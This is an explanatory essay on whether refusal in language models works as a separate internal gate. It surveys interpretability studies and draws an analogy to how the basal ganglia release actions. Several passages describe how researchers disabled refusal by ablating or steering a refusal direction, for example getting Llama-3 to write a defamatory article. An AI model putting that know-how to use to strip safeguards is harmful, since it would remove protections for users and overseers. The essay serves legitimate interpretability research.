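# Whether refusal in language models is a separable gate

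## How a chat model refuses, and how researchers look inside it

A chat model is a large language model trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. It carries out most of them and refuses some. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, whatever the reason.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of a model complying with a request and a model refusing one. When a user asks Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, for three benefits of yoga for physical health, the reply begins with "Sure" and covers flexibility, strength and back pain. When a user asks Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, it replies that it cannot create such content and offers to help with something else. Llama-3 8B can write such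 an article, since Arditi and colleagues got it to produce one by altering its internal state.

So something other than ability determined whether the model answered. The model may contain a separate mechanism, a gate, that controls whether the user gets an answer but supplies none of the answer's content. Or there may be no gate, and the model may decline certain requests using the same general machinery that writes verse when someone asks for a poem. The replies look the same in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model between the request and the first word of the reply. They mostly do so in models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

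### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both answers and refusals.

Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B, 80 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen). Interpretability researchers usually picture the process as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. For position *i* in layer *l*:

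$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. The subscript 1:*i* means that attention draws only on position *i* and the positions before it. The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because both steps are additions, the vector that leaves the last layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything the heads and MLPs added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum in full. A final matrix turns the resulting vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities.

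Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, transforms their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Broadly, MLP layers transform the information that heads move, and retrieve stored facts.

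The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. Different components can therefore write to different parts of the stream without disturbing each other, and what one component adds stays unless a later layer deletes it. This architecture allows, but does not require, a signal meaning "decline this" to travel alongside the material for an answer without changing it.

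### The chat template

Before a user's instruction reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template. The template places a marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens that follow the instruction the post-instruction tokens, and much of the research on refusal focuses on them.

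Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no position before the instruction's last token can reflect the whole request. The post-instruction tokens come later and are identical for every request, so any difference between two prompts in the activations there (the values in the residual stream) must come through attention from the earlier text. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens.

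### How training produces refusal

Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat model by post-training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations, which can include some where the assistant declines a harmful request. Preference optimisation uses comparisons between replies to make the preferred ones more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. More than one of these methods can produce refusal. Among the model families that Arditi and colleagues studied, the Qwen and Yi models got their safety behaviour from fine-tuning, while the Llama and Gemma models got theirs from preference optimisation.

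All of these methods act on outputs. Developers choose which replies to reward, and training adjusts the model's internals to produce them. Nobody designs a refusal mechanism, so researchers have to study the trained model to learn what form it takes.

Post-training measurably changes a model's internal activations. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares tuned models with their base versions by grouping similar activations. The tuned Llama-3.1 8B separates harmful from harmless prompts almost completely from layer 12 onwards, and the tuned Gemma-2-2B does so at layer 18. Neither base model does so at any layer, though a base model could still represent some information about harm without separating the prompts this completely.

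### Measuring what the activations contain

The simplest tool is the probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. A researcher collects activations on many prompts, labels each prompt (refused or answered, say) and fits the classifier. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Researchers also find directions without a classifier, by averaging the activations on two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

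A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used small networks and artificial data, and found that networks encode properties their task does not need. Probes recovered such a property well above chance even when the researchers had distributed it as random noise.

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers, A or B, and instructed it not to reveal the correct one. A linear probe recovered the correct option from the model's activations every time, but the model never gave it. Anyone who saw only the probe's result would have wrongly predicted that the model would answer correctly.

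The same caution applies to a probe that predicts refusal itself, an example that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through. High accuracy shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both the activations and the reply. For example, a probe could predict refusals well by detecting alarming vocabulary, without detecting whatever determines whether the model refuses.

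Sparse autoencoders give a finer description of a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and label them by looking at the text that activates them. In the best case, the labels are readable ("requests for hateful content"), and researchers can see which latents accompany which refusals. But the training only rewards a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, and Joshi and colleagues stress that this description need not be the only one. They also cite work in which automatic labels scored highly on random structure, so labeling a latent "refusal" is a hypothesis about what it does.

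### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If either intervention makes refusals appear or disappear, it has affected something that refusal depends on.

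Intervening on a model's activations can give very different results from probing them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down an established truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their importance to the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" output was to each. The two rankings barely overlapped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* contains a similar result for refusal. Replacing the harmful part of the activations with its harmless counterpart at layer 14 raised Gemma-2-2B's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 88%. The same replacement at layer 18, where harmful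 and harmless prompts are furthest apart, raised it to only 22%.

Interventions can also mislead, because any large enough push disturbs a network. Careful experiments therefore compare the chosen direction with random directions of equal size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), steering Gemma 2 2B along a refusal direction turned 30% of its wrong answers into refusals at one strength and 40% at a higher one. Random directions turned 3 to 20% of them into refusals. The direction matters, but without this comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole effect to it.

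A subtler problem is that steering can push a feature to values it never takes on real prompts, which may activate pathways that are normally inactive. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that becomes active on names unfamiliar to the model. Steering strongly with this latent makes the model decline to answer questions about such names. But when Che and Li set the latent to values within its natural range, the rate at which the model declined barely changed.

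Their remedy is the interchange test. It takes two matched prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not, and copies the feature's value from one run into the other. Call the prompts *c*₁ and *c*₀ and the feature's natural values on them *Z*₁ and *Z*₀, and let *Y*(*c*, *z*) be the behaviour when prompt *c* runs with the feature set to *z*. Copying the value into the prompt that lacks the behaviour gives an installation score:

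$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}$$

Suppose a model refuses 90% of one set of prompts and 10% of the matched set, and installing the feature's value raises the 10% to 50%. The score is then 40/80, or one half, meaning that the feature alone produces half of the natural difference in refusal rates. Installation therefore tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour. Removal, the reverse copy from *c*₀ into *c*₁, tests whether the model relies on the feature by measuring how much of the behaviour disappears when the feature takes its ordinary value for an answered prompt.

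The method needs closely matched prompts, which are hard to build for harmful requests because a harmless version usually differs in wording and length. Liu and colleagues therefore used an artificial instruction to withhold an answer in their main experiments. This gave them more control over the comparison, but a model that withholds an answer because the user told it to may not use the same mechanism as when it refuses to write a defamatory article.

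In any removal experiment, the behaviour may survive even if the model was using the removed information, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. If the behaviour does change, the result shows, in Joshi and colleagues' terms, that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the field's best-known finding, a single direction that steers refusal, noting that other, unidentified structures may matter just as much to refusal.

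Pruning changes a model's weights instead of its activations. A researcher sets selected weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, which alters the model for every prompt. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which removing "safety-critical" neurons made models less robust. Such a result shows that safe behaviour depends on those neurons, but not what they compute. To find out whether they also serve other purposes, the researcher has to check which abilities survive the pruning.

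### Scoring a refusal

All these experiments require counting refusals, and the count depends on the method. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual ones: searching for stock phrases, using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and using a general-purpose language model as a judge. Arditi and colleagues search for twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. They also compute a faster score that doesn't require generating a full reply. Each model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways (Gemma's usually start with "I"), so they add up the probabilities of those opening tokens and take the log-odds of the total.

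Phrase matching does not show whether the user got what he asked for. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a safety score, using a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify whether the reply is harmful. The two scores sometimes disagree. With refusal disabled, Llama-3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and replied that no such evidence exists. Phrase matching counts this safe reply as a non-refusal because it contains no stock refusal phrase. In another case, an altered Qwen model began with a stock refusal phrase and then supplied the harmful material anyway. Phrase matching counts that reply as a refusal even though the model answered, an error that bears directly on whether refusal is a separable gate.

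Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared two automatic methods of detecting refusal with human judgments. They used replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Where the three annotators agreed, a trained classifier matched them on 96.3% of replies and phrase matching on 90.0%. The annotators disagreed on roughly 11% of the replies, typically those that asked for clarification or admitted a limitation and then helped in part.

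*XSTest* (2023) has a category called partial refusal, which covers any mix of refusing and complying. Partial refusals can be hard to tell from full ones. In a check reported in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge model and the human annotator disagreed on two replies, both of which the model labelled partial refusals and the human labelled full ones. That study counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, so even this small disagreement changes the result. Other studies use different measures in different experiments. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues use a judge model when they switch refusal off and phrase matching when they switch it on, which makes the two success rates hard to compare.

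"Refusal" also covers different behaviours. Joad and colleagues sort refusals by whether the request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, too vague to answer, or harmless (over-refusal). Che and Li study a model that lacks the information needed to answer, while Liu and colleagues study one that has the information but is instructed to withhold it. A mechanism that researchers find in one of these settings may not operate in the others.

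## What a separable gate would be

On each request *x*, a gate (a mechanism that settles whether the user gets an answer, but not what the answer contains) has a state *g*(*x*) between 0 (open) and 1 (shut). Let *A*(*y* | *x*) be the probability of the reply *y* when the gate is open, and *R*(*y* | *x*) its probability when the gate is shut. The model's replies then follow

$$P(y \mid x) = g(x)\,R(y \mid x) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,A(y \mid x)$$

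Anyone can sort a model's replies into refusals and answers and then fit this formula, so a good fit is not evidence of a gate. Under the gate hypothesis, *g* must also correspond to a signal inside the model that researchers can change without changing *A*. If they open the gate on a request the model had refused, the model should give a complete and fluent answer, because the machinery that writes answers was already working.

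"Separable" means that the signal is distinct from both the model's recognition of the request, which feeds the signal, and the writing of the reply, which the signal controls. Under this definition, the gate could stay open until something shuts it or stay shut until something opens it. The basal ganglia, brain structures that hold movements back by default, are an example of the second kind.

### Six tests

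*Control* is the basic requirement. Changing one internal signal should stop refusals on requests the model normally declines and cause them on requests it normally answers. The hypothesis is doubtful if random changes of the same size have the same effect, or if refusal changes only when researchers push the signal far outside its natural range.

*Separation from recognition* requires the model's judgement of the request to stay the same when the signal changes. With the gate open, the model would write the defamatory article and, if asked, still classify it as defamatory. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements changed by only 0.02. A model that stopped refusing but could also no longer recognise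 harm would fail this test. Something like this happened in a pruning study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where deleting refusal weights also made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Separation from production* requires that researchers can damage a model's ability to refuse without damaging its ability to give ordinary answers, and vice versa.

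*Unity* means that one signal serves all kinds of refusal. It allows for several triggers, since they may all feed the same gate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two groups of features in Gemma-2-9B. Steering with one group produces refusals in the language of content safety, and steering with the other produces deflections. The two groups could be classifiers that feed a shared refusal mechanism, which is compatible with unity, or separate refusal circuits, which would contradict it. The results favour separate circuits, because the groups' effects are furthest apart at layer 20 and stay distinct up to layer 31, with some leakage there.

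*Localisation* means the gate is in an identifiable place, such as a few neighbouring layers or a handful of attention heads. Refusal fails this test if intervening on any limited part of the network cannot reproduce the effect of intervening on the whole.

*Precedence* means that the outcome is settled before the model writes the content of its reply. A signal that works only when it is renewed at every token would be evidence against precedence. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found such a signal in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. When they added a harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, its effect had vanished by the final layer. When they added it at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. But Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it replies, so a refusal could still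 be settled during the reasoning, before the reply begins.

A mechanism must pass the control test and both separation tests to be a separable gate. If only unity fails, the model may have several gates. If only localisation fails, it may have one gate spread across many components. If only precedence fails, it may have a gate that keeps acting while the model writes.

### What else could produce refusals

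A gate is most easily confused with a harm detector. The detector estimates how harmful a request is, and the model can use that estimate to refuse, to add a warning or to label the request for a moderator. A gate turns the estimate into an outcome. To distinguish the two, Kompella and Mahajan looked for cases where detection is the same but the outcome differs. Sarvam-30B often answers harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English, although its harm directions for the two are nearly parallel (a cosine of about 0.9 at layer 11). They conclude that the failure is not in detection. However, the English direction is roughly 50 to 70% longer, so a single detector with a fixed threshold could still explain part of the difference in refusals.

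Refusal might also come from a persona. Post-training teaches a model to write as a particular character, a conscientious assistant, and such a character would not write defamation. The model would then decline because the character would, without a separate step that permits or blocks the answer. Changing the persona should alter the model's tone, opinions and everyday advice as well as its refusals, whereas changing a gate should alter only the refusals. Reblitz-Richardson found that the persona direction lies where activations vary a normal amount or more, while the refusal direction lies in the tenth of the space where they vary least. The two signals are therefore probably distinct, but this doesn't show what either of them does.

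A simpler possibility is that training taught the model to begin its replies to certain requests with "I'm sorry". Ordinary next-token prediction would then produce the rest of the refusal, since text that opens with an apology tends to continue as one. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) makes use of how regular refusals are. Its software generates the start of a reply, compares it with a list of known refusal openings and keeps the reply if it still matches when the token budget runs out. (The "gate" in that title is a program outside the network.) To distinguish a learned opening phrase from a gate inside the model, researchers can hold the opening words fixed and vary the internal signal. If only the phrase matters, changing the signal should have no effect. A gate that acts only through the first few words would give the same result, but it would hardly differ from a learned phrase.

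### Gate or competition: a toy example

The remaining alternative is a competition, in which the model prepares a refusal and an answer in parallel, each with a score, and outputs the one with the higher score. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

Both designs start from a harm score between 0 and 1. In the gate design, a harm score above 0.5 blocks the answer, whatever the answer's score. In the competition design, the refusal's score is five times the harm score, and the model refuses if that exceeds the answer's score.

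| Case | Harm score | Answer score | Gate design | Competition design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.9 | 3 | Refuses | 4.5 against 3: refuses |
| Harm signal removed | 0 | 3 | Answers | 0 against 3: answers |
| Answer strengthened | 0.9 | 6 | Refuses | 4.5 against 6: answers |
| Mild request, weak answer | 0.3 | 1 | Answers | 1.5 against 1: refuses |

An experiment can distinguish the two designs by strengthening the answer while holding the harm signal fixed. Removing the harm signal can't distinguish them, because it ends refusal in both.

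Under competition, the model refuses whenever the harm score exceeds one fifth of the answer score. If every request in an experiment had an answer score of about 3, competition would behave like a gate with a threshold of about 0.6. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two only if its requests vary in answer score. The last row of the table adds a prediction about over-refusal. If refusal competes with answering, the model should refuse mildly suspicious requests that it can barely answer.

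Some evidence suggests that thresholds do vary. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) strengthened an internal signal for politically sensitive content in Qwen3-8B across 15 topics, and the model began refusing different topics at different signal strengths. This pattern could come from a competition in which some answers are stronger than others, or from a gate whose detector responds more to some topics than to others. Distinguishing the two requires holding the harm signal fixed.

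Holding the harm signal fixed is difficult in practice, because rewording a request to make the answer easier may also change how harmful the request looks. Researchers would therefore have to strengthen the answer inside the model while keeping the harm signal at its original value. They would also have to keep the answer's strength within the range it reaches on ordinary requests. The next-token scores depend on the sum of everything in the residual stream, so a large enough push towards the answer will produce it even if the model has a gate.

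Finding some components that favour refusal and others that oppose it doesn't settle the matter either, because they could be part of a competition between refusing and answering or of a gate that combines signals for and against refusing. In the last layer of Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that one block pushes towards refusal and the attention heads push against it. Halving the attention output turned 54% of the compliant replies to harmful requests into refusals. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, Frank found one group of heads that favours refusal and another that opposes it. The two groups' contributions tend to move in opposite directions. To tell a competition from a gate, we would need to know whether the opposing components carry the content of the answer or only a signal not to refuse.

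### Double dissociation and its limits

The test for separation from production comes from neuropsychology, which infers how the mind is organised from what people can and cannot do after brain damage. Medler (2005) recounts the classic case. Patients with damage in one region of the left frontal lobe understood speech fairly well but could not speak, while patients with damage in the temporal lobe spoke but understood little.

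One such group would not have been enough. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but runs badly. Walking also uses the knee but demands less of it. Similarly, a lesion that ruins a model's answers and spares its refusals may only show that a two-line apology is easier to write than a page of instructions. Researchers therefore also look for a lesion that removes refusals and leaves answers intact. Together, the two lesions form a double dissociation.

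Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber and describes a problem that Tim Shallice identified in 1988. Suppose that two tasks draw on one shared resource. Performance on the first survives light damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with light damage might score 95 and 70 on the two tasks, and a patient with severe damage 10 and 40. Each patient is better at a different task, but damage to a single resource explains both results, since the second patient is worse than the first on both tasks. Shallice therefore compares the patients with each other on each task, and requires that one do better on the first task and the other on the second. Damage to a single resource cannot produce that pattern, provided that losing some of the resource never improves performance on either task.

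Refusal doesn't meet this condition, because a model cannot both fully refuse and fully answer the same request. Anything that weakens one therefore tends to raise the count of the other, which can badly mislead researchers. In the toy competition, if the multiplier on harm is cut from 5 to 3, the refusal scores 2.7 and loses to an answer scoring 3. If the multiplier is raised to 10, the refusal scores 9 and beats even an answer scoring 6. Changing this one number produces a perfect crossover between a model that answers and a model that refuses, without damaging either ability. To show that a model has lost the ability to answer, researchers have to measure its answers without refusal interfering, as Orgad and colleagues did.

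The definition of refusal also matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to feed-forward layers (MLPs) pushes models towards vague content and short or formulaic strings. A scorer that matches stock phrases could wrongly count some of this output as refusal.

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that separate modules exist. Shallice's own counterexample is two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each sees what the other misses, but nobody would call neighbouring patches of the visual system separate modules.

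Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a similar result in an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. No component was dedicated to either concrete or abstract words, yet damage in one place hurt abstract words more, and damage in another hurt concrete words more. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that both kinds of word used the same two sets of connections, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the "clean-up" connections that tidied the network's representation of meaning. Abstract words had fewer features and relied more on the direct connections from spelling.

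In the same way, refusals and answers may depend on different parts of one shared system, because refusals are short and similar while answers are long and varied. A double dissociation would then show which parts each depends on, but not that one gates the other.

Bullinaria disputes how widely Plaut's result applies. Plaut's two damage sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so whether they count as modules depends on what "module" means. Plaut's network was also small, with only ten units in each hidden layer. In a small network, a single unit can contribute so much to the output that removing it changes the results erratically. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater used larger networks, apparent double dissociations became one-way. Language models are much larger, but a large network doesn't necessarily spread its work evenly. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful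 output by deleting about one weight in 100,000 or fewer.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues trained a simpler network ten times, made ten copies of each version and cut random connections between spelling and meaning in all hundred. The damage was of the same kind throughout, but most copies became worse at abstract words and some became worse at concrete ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve. A neuropsychologist who publishes the two most striking patients may be publishing the tails. Language model researchers can avoid this by lesioning as many identical copies of a model as they like and reporting the average.

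Lesions could also fail to expose a gate that a model does have. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules.

Davies treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which favours whichever theory explains it best but doesn't prove any theory. A gate is a good explanation of a double dissociation in a chat model if the effect holds on average over many lesions, random lesions of equal size don't reproduce it, and other tests also support a gate.

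### Definitions that researchers have used

Researchers who report finding a gate have meant different things by the word. Orgad and colleagues define it by location, as a bottleneck in a narrow band of layers. Deleting the relevant weights in that band should have as much effect as deleting them throughout the model. They decided in advance that the band could include at most a quarter of the layers, which is eight in a 32-layer model, and that the harmfulness score after deleting weights there had to be within 0.05 of the score after full deletion. Refusal met this standard in all three models they tested, with bands of five to seven layers.

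To its credit, this definition is easy to check and could have failed, but it covers only control and localisation. If a model computed its harm score in five layers and passed it to a competition elsewhere, deleting weights in those five layers would end refusal just as effectively.

Frank defines a gate as a component that has a large causal effect on the outcome but adds little to the output directly, much as a thermostat controls a room's heating without producing heat. Frank measures the direct contribution by calculating how much a component's own output raises the score of refusal words relative to answer words, and measures the causal effect by using the interchange test on sensitive and harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this method identified a single attention head that directly contributes under 1% of the output signal.

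Low direct output fits the requirement that a gate supply no content. But "large" is relative, since swapping that head's activation changed the signal by only 1.1%, though this was more than for any other head. The definition also admits components that help recognize sensitive prompts. An attention head that moves information about the mention of a sensitive event to the end of the prompt would have much influence and little direct output, and the head Frank identified does attend mainly to the sensitive word.

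Reblitz-Richardson defines the refusal gate as the direction given by the average difference between activations on refused and answered requests, measured at the token just before the reply begins. In the four models tested, activations at that token have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so the signal passes through a narrow channel. The definition specifies where and when the gate operates, and the OLMo-3 experiment adds evidence that the gate controls refusal and is separate from moral judgement. Its weakness is that an average difference picks up everything that distinguishes refused requests from answered ones, including how harmful they are.

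None of the three definitions requires strengthening the answer while holding the harm signal fixed, so a competition could satisfy all three.

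## How the basal ganglia release actions

In the vertebrate brain, a gate and a competition may be parts of one mechanism. According to an influential theory, the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, compare the actions an animal could take, block nearly all of them, and unblock the one with the strongest support. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) reached this theory in *The basal ganglia* by asking what any animal or robot needs in order to choose between actions, then looking for brain structures that fit.

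### The selection problem

An animal has separate neural systems for finding food, finding water and escaping from predators, but they all use the same muscles. If the systems for finding food and escaping drove the legs at once, the animal might neither eat nor escape. Redgrave and colleagues call this a selection problem, in which several systems need a limited resource at the same time and something has to determine which one gets it.

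The strength of each system's claim is called its salience. Salience depends on the surroundings (food in view), on the animal's state (low energy reserves) and on what it has learned. The most salient action should usually go ahead. A good selector also settles close contests quickly and completely, keeps the losing systems from disturbing the winner's movements, and has some persistence. Without persistence, a hungry, thirsty animal would keep switching between food and water, because each mouthful of food makes it slightly less hungry.

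Engineers and biologists have proposed several designs for choosing between competing behaviours. In the robots of Rodney Brooks, behaviours form a fixed hierarchy and higher ones override lower ones, but the right order becomes hard to find as the robot gets more complex. In another design, every system inhibits every other, and the strongest suppresses the rest. With *n* systems, this takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections. A central switch takes only 2*n*, one from each system and one back to it. For three systems, both designs need six connections. For twenty, mutual inhibition needs 380 and a central switch needs 40. Adding a twenty-first system takes 40 more connections with mutual inhibition and two more with a central switch.

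Redgrave and colleagues also argue that a separate switch is easier to improve, because evolution can change it without disturbing perception or movement. They contrast this arrangement with certain invertebrate circuits, in which the same neurons produce the movements and switch between them.

These arguments explain why a central switch would be useful, but they don't show that the brain has one. Redgrave and colleagues expect that much of the brain's selection happens outside the basal ganglia, without any central device, and that the basal ganglia settle conflicts between systems that are far apart.

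### The circuit, step by step

Systems that can start an action have direct connections to the brain's motor centres. Much of the input to the basal ganglia comes from side branches of these same fibres. A command therefore travels both straight to the motor centres, where it is blocked, and through the basal ganglia, which can lift the block.

The second route begins in the striatum, the main input structure, which receives excitation from nearly the whole cortex. Striatal neurons are mostly silent until excited. They project to the output nuclei, which are the internal part of the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Output neurons, by contrast, fire all the time, at about 30 spikes per second in rodents and 60 in primates, according to Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*. They release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits the neurons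 it reaches, and this steady effect is called tonic inhibition. It acts on the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex, and on motor centres in the brainstem, including the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head.

Striatal neurons are inhibitory too. When a command excites a group of them, they inhibit the output neurons they connect to, and those neurons pause. The motor centre can then respond to the command that has been arriving by the direct route. This process, in which one inhibitory neuron silences another and so allows the action to go ahead, is called disinhibition.

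The direct pathway runs from the striatum to the output nuclei. In the indirect pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei. Because the first inhibitory step weakens the second, activity in the indirect pathway raises output firing and strengthens the block. The hyperdirect pathway skips the striatum and runs from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus and then to the output nuclei.

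Mannella and Baldassarre (2015), in *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia*, describe the direct pathway as a set of parallel channels, each ending in its own part of the output nuclei. The subthalamic nucleus, by contrast, excites the output nuclei broadly. A strongly supported action therefore lowers the output in its own channel and raises it in neighbouring ones, which turns a small difference in support into a large difference in output.

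Dopamine makes release easier by strengthening the response of direct-pathway neurons and weakening that of indirect-pathway neurons. In Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, the nigra is overactive and keeps the superior colliculus inhibited, and patients have trouble starting movements.

Theorists who agree on this circuit can disagree about where the choice happens. Redgrave and colleagues hold that the basal ganglia choose between competing actions. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes a different account by Atsushi Nambu, in which the cortex has already chosen the action and the basal ganglia gate controls only its timing. The cortex first holds back all movements through the hyperdirect pathway, then sends a second signal through the direct pathway to release the chosen one at the right moment.

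### Permission without instructions

Removing inhibition from a motor centre doesn't specify the movement. The released neurons respond to whatever excitation reaches them from elsewhere, and do little without it. The selector can therefore work from an action's salience alone, without a description of the action, as Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*. In Mannella and Baldassarre's model, the basal ganglia likewise select a broad pattern of cortical activity, while connections within the cortex supply the moment-to-moment detail.

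Still, releasing only one channel carries some information, since unblocking a leftward glance but not a rightward one determines which of the two happens. Omnipause neurons, which are in the brainstem rather than the basal ganglia, are a purer case of permission. They fire steadily while the eyes are still and inhibit the neurons that drive saccades, the fast jumps of the eyes from one point to another. *Transmitter and ion channel profiles of saccadic omnipause neurons* describes how they stop firing 10 to 12 milliseconds before a saccade in any direction and start again when it ends, so their pause does not indicate where the eyes will go.

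Saccades also provide the classic evidence for a gate in the basal ganglia. The superior colliculus contains a map of possible gaze targets, and activity at one point on the map drives a saccade to the matching location. The nigra inhibits this map. Coe, Trappenberg and Munoz (2019), in *Modeling Saccadic Action Selection*, cite recordings by Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz in which the inhibition lifted at one location at the time of the movement. They call this an inhibitory gate and distinguish it from a second process, in other neurons of the basal ganglia, which holds back all saccades at once.

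Interventions support the recordings. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on Eye Movements and Vestibular Function* reports that animals made spontaneous saccades towards the opposite side when researchers silenced the nigra with muscimol, a drug that mimics GABA. Disrupting the connection from nigra to colliculus makes it harder to keep the eyes still, according to *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*.

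Stimulating the nigra should have the opposite effect to silencing it. In *Evidence for a task-dependent switch in subthalamo-nigral basal ganglia signaling*, weak currents in the monkey nigra did suppress saccades, either to the opposite side or, at 21 of 68 sites, to both sides. But the review of deep brain stimulation also cites work in which stimulating the nigra made saccades start sooner and fall short of their targets. Because the stimulation results conflict, the silencing experiments are firmer evidence.

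Rats show most clearly that releasing an action does not determine its content. Redgrave and colleagues describe rats that had received either muscimol in the nigra or a drug that blocks GABA in the colliculus. The rats could not stop themselves from turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could, and they did not get used to repeated touches. Either drug removed the inhibition, and the position of the touch determined where the rat turned.

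### The gating formula

Prescott and colleagues put this theory into equations and used them to control a small wheeled robot. The robot played the part of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. It could look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder (its food), pick one up, or put one down in a lit corner. Five subsystems computed these actions all the time, each producing a motor vector, a list of target values for the two wheel speeds and the gripper. A model of the basal ganglia received the salience of each action and returned an inhibitory output *y* for its channel. The gating signal for channel *i* was

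$$e_i = L\!\left(1 - \frac{y_i}{c}\right), \qquad L(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & a < 0 \\ a & 0 \le a \le 1 \\ 1 & a > 1 \end{cases}$$

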